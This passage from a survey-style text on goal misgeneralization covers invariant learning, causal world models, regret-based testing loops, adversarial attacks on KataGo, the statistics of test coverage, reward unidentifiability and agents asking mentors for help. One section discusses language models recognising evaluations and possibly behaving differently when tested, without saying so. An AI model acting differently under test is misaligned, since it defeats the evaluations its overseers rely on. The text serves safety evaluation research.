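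Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments this takes when the input is a linear mixture of reliable and misleading features. If there are $E$ environments and the misleading features have $d_e$ dimensions, then under mild conditions the method's best solution uses only reliable features if and only if

$$E > d_e.$$

With 20 misleading dimensions, the designer needs at least 21 environments, even with unlimited data from each.

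For example, suppose colour and position have strengths 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second. Each cue varies, but their sum is 3 in both environments, so the sum looks like a reliable feature. In a third environment, with strengths 2 and 2, the sum is 4. No weighted sum of the two strengths is the same in all three environments unless both weights are zero.

A tester who can change colour and position directly can break both correlations in a single training distribution by varying both features independently of the reward. The theorem is more relevant to factors that nobody varies on purpose, which differ between environments only by accident and may far outnumber the environments.

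Better methods can work with far fewer environments. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, assume that the way misleading features vary together has a random component in each environment. In each round, their algorithm takes a fresh batch of environments and keeps only combinations of features whose statistics match across the batch. A misleading combination may match in one batch by chance, but is unlikely to match again in the next. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of misleading dimensions, while ordinary training and IRM can still fail unless there are more environments than dimensions. This is a reason to use fresh levels in each round of the test-and-randomize loop too.

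More environments don't help if the method can't use them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple problem in which two environments are enough to identify the reliable predictors, but a version of IRM still fails to find them.

For non-linear features, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues built a predictor that ignores the misleading features on almost all the training data but uses them on nearly all data from a sufficiently different environment. IRM barely penalizes this predictor. The proof shows that such predictors exist and can score well, but not that training will find one. An agent could similarly pursue the intended goal in levels close to those in training and a proxy everywhere else. To rule this out, the tests would have to cover roughly the whole range of levels in which the agent will operate.

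### What an agent would need to know to pass every test

To do well after every possible change, an agent would need to know a lot about its environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study local interventions, which change one variable without regard to the others (such as moving an object two squares to the right), and mixtures, which apply one of several interventions at random. They prove that if an agent has low regret after all such changes, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model, which describes what affects what and how strongly. The model becomes exact as the regret approaches zero.

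The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns a point for guessing which of two doors hides the cheese. When a lamp is red, the cheese is behind the left door with probability $q$, which the tester doesn't know. The tester tells the agent that with probability $p$ someone has turned the lamp red, and that otherwise the cheese is behind the right door. The chance that the cheese is on the left is then $pq$, so the agent should guess left if $pq > 1/2$. If the agent switches its guess at $p = 0.625$, the tester can infer that a red lamp puts the cheese on the left with probability $q = 1/(2 \times 0.625) = 0.8$.

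The theorem has several conditions:

- It holds for almost all environments, with exceptions for finely balanced ones.
- The changes must include every variable that affects the reward, even those the agent can't see.
- The reward function must be known and stay the same.
- The agent's decision can't affect its reward by changing the environment, which excludes mazes and most other reinforcement learning tasks.

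Richens and Everitt expected that the last condition could be relaxed. According to the title of a later paper, cited in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), the result holds "even under mediation", meaning when decisions do affect the environment.

The agent in the theorem is also told which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that performs as well without being told must know at least as much about the environment.

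The kind of robustness matters because, according to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent can handle many tasks in one environment without knowing the causal relation between variables that change at the same time.

A real loop of testing and randomizing covers only a small share of possible changes, so passing it implies at most that the agent has a partial model of its environment. Even if the model were perfect, we couldn't tell from it which goal the agent pursues, because Richens and Everitt also prove that the same model is enough to find a good policy for any other reward that depends on the same variables. For example, an agent that knew exactly how the cheese and the corner were related could use that knowledge to reach either.

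### When regret stops falling

A search for high-regret levels can get stuck on levels where the agent's regret can't fall any further. Beukman and colleagues give the example of T-shaped mazes with no clue to which way the goal lies, where regret stays at 1. Regret in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, so the search neglects them even if the agent is bad at them.

Their solution works in rounds. The first round trains the agent to minimize its worst-case regret. The second round fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels chosen so far, then looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels. Ordinary mazes look different from T-mazes, so the agent can improve in ordinary mazes without changing what it does in T-mazes. With each further round, the worst regret in the remaining levels falls or stays the same, and regret in the earlier levels doesn't change.

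This was tested in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The agent can see the correct lever in some levels, but it is hidden in others, where rewards and penalties are ten times as large. Average regret in a hidden level can't fall below about 19.7, while regret in a visible level never exceeds 2. Agents trained only on the highest-regret levels guessed as well as possible in hidden levels but failed when they could see the answer. Agents trained in rounds always chose correctly when the answer was visible.

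The guarantee assumes that training fully converges in each round, which may not happen, and the process could take as many rounds as there are levels. In practice, Beukman and colleagues suggest a small number of rounds, such as four. They designed these experiments to have unavoidable regret and note that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Still, a tester who stopped the loop just because the highest regret had stopped falling could miss many levels in which the agent could improve.

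### Several rounds in practice

No published study seems to take a reinforcement learning agent through several full rounds of changing environment factors, randomizing the ones that cause trouble, and retraining. Alavi ran a similar loop on image classifiers. With the bird photographs, Alavi found both the background and the watermark in the first round and nothing new in the second. Both cues were on the list of changes to try, so the elimination argument should work in this case.

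The closest study of reinforcement learning changes the agent's opponent instead of its environment. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do. KataGo has a weakness that even amateurs can learn to exploit. An opponent can get it to form a ring of stones and then capture the ring, because KataGo doesn't detect the danger.

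In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version usually beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42 per cent of games against it, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. A separately trained attacker won 81 per cent against a version that searched less. Training that attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended program. Both attackers used variations on the old trick that made little difference to a human player.

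A tester who repeated only the earlier attacks would have thought the loop had nearly converged. Training had taught KataGo to handle the examples it saw, but not to recognize in general when a ring was in danger. Randomizing a coin's position could fail in the same way if the agent learned to handle only the positions it practised.

Each round of KataGo's training continued from the previous version. This saves computing power and keeps the agent's skills, but it may preserve old proxies, as it did in the maze agents that trained on one goal and then another. Retraining from scratch on all the levels collected so far avoids carrying over old proxies, but it produces a different agent, so the old test results no longer apply.

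Retraining from scratch doesn't help if the training method causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network, and it lost to the ring trick too. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself and may never face an opponent that tries the trick.

No experiment has directly compared the two approaches over a full loop of testing and randomizing. A tester could use each approach to train several agents on the same final set of levels, then repeat the tests from every round. If only the agents with continued training still followed an old proxy, they probably carried it over from earlier training.

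### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to end the loop when no change to a single factor alters what the agent does. Alavi shows how this rule can fail when several cues support each other. In an experiment with eight cues, changing one rarely altered the classifier's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. In 3 of 5 seeds, the rule identified no cues to randomize.

A more sensitive rule detected all eight cues. It measured how much each change shifted how strongly the classifier preferred its answer, compared with changes known to be irrelevant. For an agent, a tester could compare the probabilities of its actions before and after a change. This may lead to more randomization than necessary, because an agent can respond slightly to a factor that never makes it fail.

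However the tester chooses the factors, a clean round gives only a statistical limit on the failure rate. If an agent failed in 1 per cent of levels, its chance of passing 300 independent tests would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

If an agent passes all 300 tests, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. For $n$ tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence is roughly $3/n$.

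This applies only to levels drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose the coin is behind the starting point in one test level in 1,000. A set of 300 tests has only a 26 per cent chance of including such a level, so an agent that always fails on these levels will probably pass. If half the levels in real use are like this, the agent will fail at least half the time.

The limit also applies only to the agent tested. If ten agents trained with different seeds all pass, up to about 26 per cent of agents from the same training procedure could still fail, at the same level of confidence.

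Repeating the loop until an agent passes every test in a round makes the result less reliable. Suppose every retrained agent still fails in 1 per cent of levels. Each has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests by luck, so the chance that at least one of ten agents passes is about 40 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent over ten rounds, the tester needs about 530 tests in each round.

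The final tests should use levels that were not used to choose factors or train the agent. Alavi sets the same requirement for the data behind a statistical guarantee for image classifiers. That guarantee covers only the kinds of change that the tester tried, and only one change at a time.

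## Which proxies can no constructible environment expose?

A test can't expose a proxy that differs from the intended goal only in situations the tester can't build, or only in situations where nobody has decided what the agent should do. Repeating the test-and-randomize loop doesn't help in either case, because every round uses the same level generator and reward. A proxy that matches the intended goal in every possible situation can't be exposed either, but it does no harm.

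For any suspected proxy, the tester can therefore ask whether it diverges from the intended goal in some possible situation, whether anyone can build that situation, and whether anyone can score what the agent does there.

| What the agent pursues | Does any situation separate it from the goal? | Can the tester build one? | Can the tester score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin, with every reward doubled | No | – | – |
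| The right-hand end of the level | Yes | Yes, by moving the coin | Yes |
| Speed, at the cost of damage that appears after the test ends | Yes | Not within the test's length | Yes, if the damage is visible |
| Yellow objects, after training on yellow lines | Yes | Yes, with a gem and a red line | Not until the designer decides |

### Goals that no behaviour can tell apart

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, usually assuming that the agent acts optimally. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why this can fail.

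Representational unidentifiability means that different numbers can describe the same incentives. Let $R(s)$ be the reward for arriving in situation $s$. For any $\alpha > 0$ and any constant $c$, the reward function

$$R'(s) = \alpha R(s) + c$$

has the same best policies as $R$ in every environment. The change is like paying someone in cents instead of dollars and adding a fixed allowance. An agent with the same reward everywhere is a further case. It has no reason to prefer any behaviour, so no observation can rule it out.

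The proof covers environments that run forever, but a CoinRun level ends when the agent touches the coin, so a bonus of 1 point per step would change the best policy completely. An agent that stayed alive for all 1,000 steps would collect about 632 points at the usual discount, compared with 10 for the coin. Whether two goals are equivalent therefore depends on which situations can occur.

Experimental unidentifiability means that two different reward functions produce the same behavior in the environments the observer has seen, but not in every environment. Amin and Singh describe a grid in which an agent always takes a shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y, which lies on some of those paths. When the walls are rearranged, the agent's route shows that y matters too. In another maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps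 away and y is at most 4, which reveals how much it values y relative to x.

An experimenter who could build any environment would need only about 24 to estimate the rewards of 100 squares. To find the square with the highest reward, the experimenter pairs up the squares and lets the agent either stay or jump to the partner square. Each environment halves the number of candidates, so this takes about seven. Finding the lowest takes about seven more. Then, in each remaining square, the agent chooses between staying and a gamble that sends it to either the best or the worst square. By adjusting the odds over ten environments, the experimenter can estimate every reward to within about a thousandth of the range between the lowest and highest.

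Nobody can build these environments out of maze walls, because walls don't let an agent jump across the maze. Amin and Singh acknowledge this and also study an experimenter with a limited set of environments, who can't resolve any ambiguity that remains after trying all of them.

Langosco and colleagues connect goal misgeneralization to the experimental kind of unidentifiability because it can arise when the agent doesn't encounter situations that distinguish its goal from the intended one until test time. If the tester's set of environments doesn't include those situations, the agent first encounters them in use.

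### Why complete equivalence is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which reward functions share all their best policies in a given environment. One well-known family adds a term to the reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

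Here $a$ is the action, and $\Phi$ gives each situation a number, which must be 0 once the episode is over. If $\Phi$ is higher near the coin, the agent earns a bonus for approaching the coin and loses that bonus if it retreats. Over a whole episode the extra terms add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting situation. The agent can't change this total, so its best policy stays the same.

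An agent that pursued the modified reward would technically have the wrong goal, but this would make no difference to anyone, because an agent can do harm only through its actions and both goals call for the same actions in every situation. Skalse and colleagues point out more generally that ambiguity about a reward function doesn't matter if all the candidates lead to the same outcome.

The argument assumes that the agent plays perfectly. Two rewards with the same best policies can rank imperfect policies differently, and real training may stop at an imperfect one. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to require that the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

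The argument also fails if the goals agree only in the environments that someone has tried. Suppose a robot can press a button that is equally likely to open room A or room B. One reward function gives 1 point in either room, and another gives 2 points in A and none in B. Pressing the button earns 1 point on average with either function, so the same behaviour is best under both. If the button always opens room B in real use, pressing it earns 1 point under the first function and none under the second.

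Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general version. A learned reward function can fit the training data perfectly and still assign any value to actions whose effects differ between training and use. They mention robots trained in simulation as a typical case. The proof relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads, as in the example. Perfect agreement in the simulator therefore can't rule out a harmful reward function, though the proof doesn't show that a learning method would pick one.

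### Cues that every simulated level shares

In CoinRun, "touch the coin" and "end the level without dying" describe the same event. Moving or recolouring the coin doesn't separate them, because touching it still ends the level. A tester who can rewrite the game could let the level continue after the agent touches the coin and add a door that ends it without reward. Training on such levels would penalize an agent that had only learned to end the level.

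The on-screen display of collected keys, which sometimes distracted the agent in Keys and Chests, is a similar cue. Holding many keys and filling the display coincide however the tester arranges the maze. Hiding the display would separate them, but the tester has to suspect the display and have access to the code that draws the screen.

Which environments are constructible thus depends on the tester's tools. A level generator can move objects, changing the game's code can alter the rules, and a different simulator can change how objects look and collide. Each step exposes proxies that the previous one could not. But some proxies may remain hidden in every available simulator. For example, a simulated robot hand might learn to grip objects in a simulator that lets its fingers sink slightly into the surface. If every available simulator has this fault, gripping firmly and sinking the fingers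 in coincide in all of them, so a few trials with a real hand would reveal more about this proxy than many more simulated levels.

### Costs that arrive after the test

Suppose a warehouse robot saves a second by taking corners fast, but fast cornering wears out a wheel after 50,000 corners. In a test of 1,000 steps, "deliver quickly" and "deliver quickly without damaging the robot" have the same best policy.

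Longer tests help if they are practical. The shield-gathering agent's odd preference appeared within 200 simulated steps, but a wheel that fails after months of use is much harder to test.

The scoring has to count damage over the full length of the test. With a discount of 0.999 per step, damage that occurs 10,000 steps later counts for only about 0.005 per cent of its full value. A tester who ran the long test but scored it by the training return would see almost no difference between a careful robot and a careless one. It is better to record the damage separately.

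The tester can also start the robot with a nearly worn-out wheel instead of waiting for the wheel to wear down. This shows whether the robot slows down when the wheel is about to fail, but only for kinds of damage that someone has foreseen.

### Situations that exist only at scale

Some situations are rare in tests and common for particular users. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test drives seldom include snow, and an owner who lives where it snows all the time. If one test drive in 1,000 is snowy, the earlier $3/n$ rule implies that a tester needs about 3,000 random drives for a 95 per cent chance of including snow. Srivastava also proves a limit on what anyone can conclude from a smaller number. Suppose the car might be perfectly safe in snow or certain to crash, and the owner drives in nothing else.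 After 1,000 random drives, no way of analysing the results can guarantee an average error below

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.09,$$

or 9 percentage points, in the estimate of this owner's risk.

This is a limit on random sampling. A tester who thinks of snow can go and find some, and so can test how the car behaves in it.

Situations that agents create by acting in large numbers are harder to test. Suppose road A takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 delivery robots on it, while road B always takes 15. A robot tested alone arrives sooner on road A, so "take road A" and "arrive as soon as possible" lead to the same choice. If 2,000 robots all take road A, each needs 30 minutes. Robots that knew about the traffic and pursued the intended goal of arriving as soon as possible would start taking road B once about 500 were on road A.

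A tester can simulate 2,000 copies of the robot, which may be enough for traffic. But the simulation also has to include how other drivers, customers and competing robots respond, and some of those responses may not exist until the robots are in use.

### When the test itself is the cue

Every level a tester builds is a test. If an agent's behaviour depends on recognising this, good test results don't show how it behaves elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that, for such agents, a finite set of tests can identify only a group of policies that behave alike under test. The dependence may be accidental, as when an agent has overfitted to regularities in the test material, or it may serve a purpose, but the two look the same during the test.

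This is mainly a concern for language models, which can often tell tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which was which. It measured the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from ordinary use, where guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies scored higher than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts and ordinary prompts also produced distinguishable internal activity in all six models it studied.

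Neither result shows that models act on what they recognise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of whether recognition changes behaviour. Some found clear effects, which varied in size and direction between models, and others found small effects or none.

Testers can't rely on models to mention that they have noticed a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, which compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of the tests, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5, but it raised the subject unprompted in 2.3 per cent, down from 11.0 per cent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, also warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it hasn't noticed a test.

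Reading the answer from a model's internal activity would avoid this problem, but the methods aren't ready. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a symbol to its answers whenever it recognised a test, but none of the three families of methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol. For now, testers can report how recognisable their tests are, as Li and colleagues recommend, and compare the results with behaviour in ordinary use.

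### Levels that nobody can score yet

The maze with the yellow gem and the red line is easy to build, but the regret of the agent's choice is undefined until the designer decides whether the goal is yellow objects or lines. If reaching the correct object gives a reward of 1 and reaching either object ends the episode, the possibilities are as follows.

| What the agent does | Regret if yellow objects are the goal | Regret if lines are the goal |
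|---|---|---|
| Goes to the gem | 0 | 1 |
| Goes to the red line | 1 | 0 |
| Picks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An algorithm that minimized the worst regret over both columns would train the agent to pick at random, which is probably not what any designer wants. Searching for high-regret levels doesn't help either, because the search has to assume one of the columns before it can rank the levels.

Such cases can arise without odd-looking objects. Suppose a CoinRun level contains a second player who is about to take the coin. The designer may have wanted this agent to get the coin, or may have wanted any player to get it. The agent was always alone in training, so the designer never had to choose between these goals.

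A test in such a level is still useful because it shows the designer that there is a decision to make. It is best to decide before looking at the agent's behaviour, because afterwards it is tempting to approve whatever the agent did.

### Learning from levels without rewards

One response is to let the agent look at new situations before anyone has scored them. Armstrong and colleagues did this to produce the coin-seeking CoinRun agent mentioned earlier. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, mostly by moving right and without receiving rewards, and saved the images from its first 50 steps in each. An algorithm then compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

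A person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate reward function and chose the coin, providing a single bit of information. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward. After this training, it reached 71.70 per cent of coins, against 55.50 per cent for the policy of moving right.

The researchers also trained an agent without the person's input, to maximize the average of the two candidate rewards. It got the coin in 65.42 per cent of levels. This compromise can work in CoinRun because reaching the end and getting the coin are often compatible. It wouldn't help in the maze with the gem and the line, where choosing one object rules out the other.

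The method requires less foresight from the designer, since nobody had to name the coin's position as the factor to test. But the agent still needs access to levels in which the two goals differ. With fifty levels that all had the coin at the end, the algorithm could not have distinguished the goals. The evidence is also thin, because the algorithm is proprietary and the researchers tested it in one game. They didn't compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 28 per cent is due to the goal and how much to pits and monsters.

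Related methods for image classifiers depend heavily on which unlabelled examples they receive. They train several classifiers to agree on the training data and differ on the unlabelled examples, in the hope that one learns the intended rule. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) tested one such method, DivDis, on a simple task with a true cue and a misleading one. DivDis found the true rule when the cues were unrelated in the unlabelled examples, but not when they always indicated opposite labels.

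A designer who collects only examples in which the cues conflict could get a worse result from DivDis, even though such examples seem the most informative. The likely reason is that DivDis looks for classifiers whose answers are statistically independent. If two rules always give opposite answers, each answer can be predicted from the other, so the method avoids that pair.

### Asking for help

An agent could also ask a supervisor when it meets something unfamiliar after deployment, so nobody has to build the situation in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to this approach for cases where no level available before deployment separates the proxy from the goal.

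Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested it in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin at the end of the level and another with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the second acted as its supervisor and chose its next action. In one group of methods, the first agent asked for help when it was unusually uncertain about what to do. In another, it asked when an anomaly detector flagged the current image, or the network's internal representation of it, as unlike those from training.

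With every method, the agent got the coin more often than it did alone. But an agent that asked for help at random moments did better than those that asked when uncertain, and about as well as the best anomaly detector. The uncertain agents rarely asked when they passed the coin. They asked mostly at the far right wall, where the coin should have been, after they had already missed it.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly in the test levels to decide when to ask. Such training isn't possible in real use, but it shows what a policy can learn from a given input. The policy that saw the raw image asked in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent. It seemed to ask near ledges, where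 many of the coins happened to be.

The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state does not appear to represent the coin. This fits the earlier finding that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, and it would explain why an anomaly detector that uses the agent's internal state doesn't respond to a moved coin. But the evidence is indirect. The second policy may have failed to use information that was there, and its input came from the network's second-to-last layer, so earlier layers could still represent the coin. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to predict whether a coin is in view from each layer's activity.

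If the conclusion is right, the same training that produces the proxy can also remove the agent's ability to detect when the proxy fails. Running right was enough to earn the reward during training, so training did not push the network to represent the coin's appearance. A detector that works from the raw image avoids this problem, but the one Trinh and colleagues tried did only slightly better than the uncertainty-based methods, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels.

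A larger follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), also found no reliable method. It compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control and when to take it back, in 19 environments. None was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policy.

Asking for help also requires a supervisor who knows the answer. The supervisor would have to make the decision the designer left open about the yellow gem and the red line, but only if such a maze appeared.
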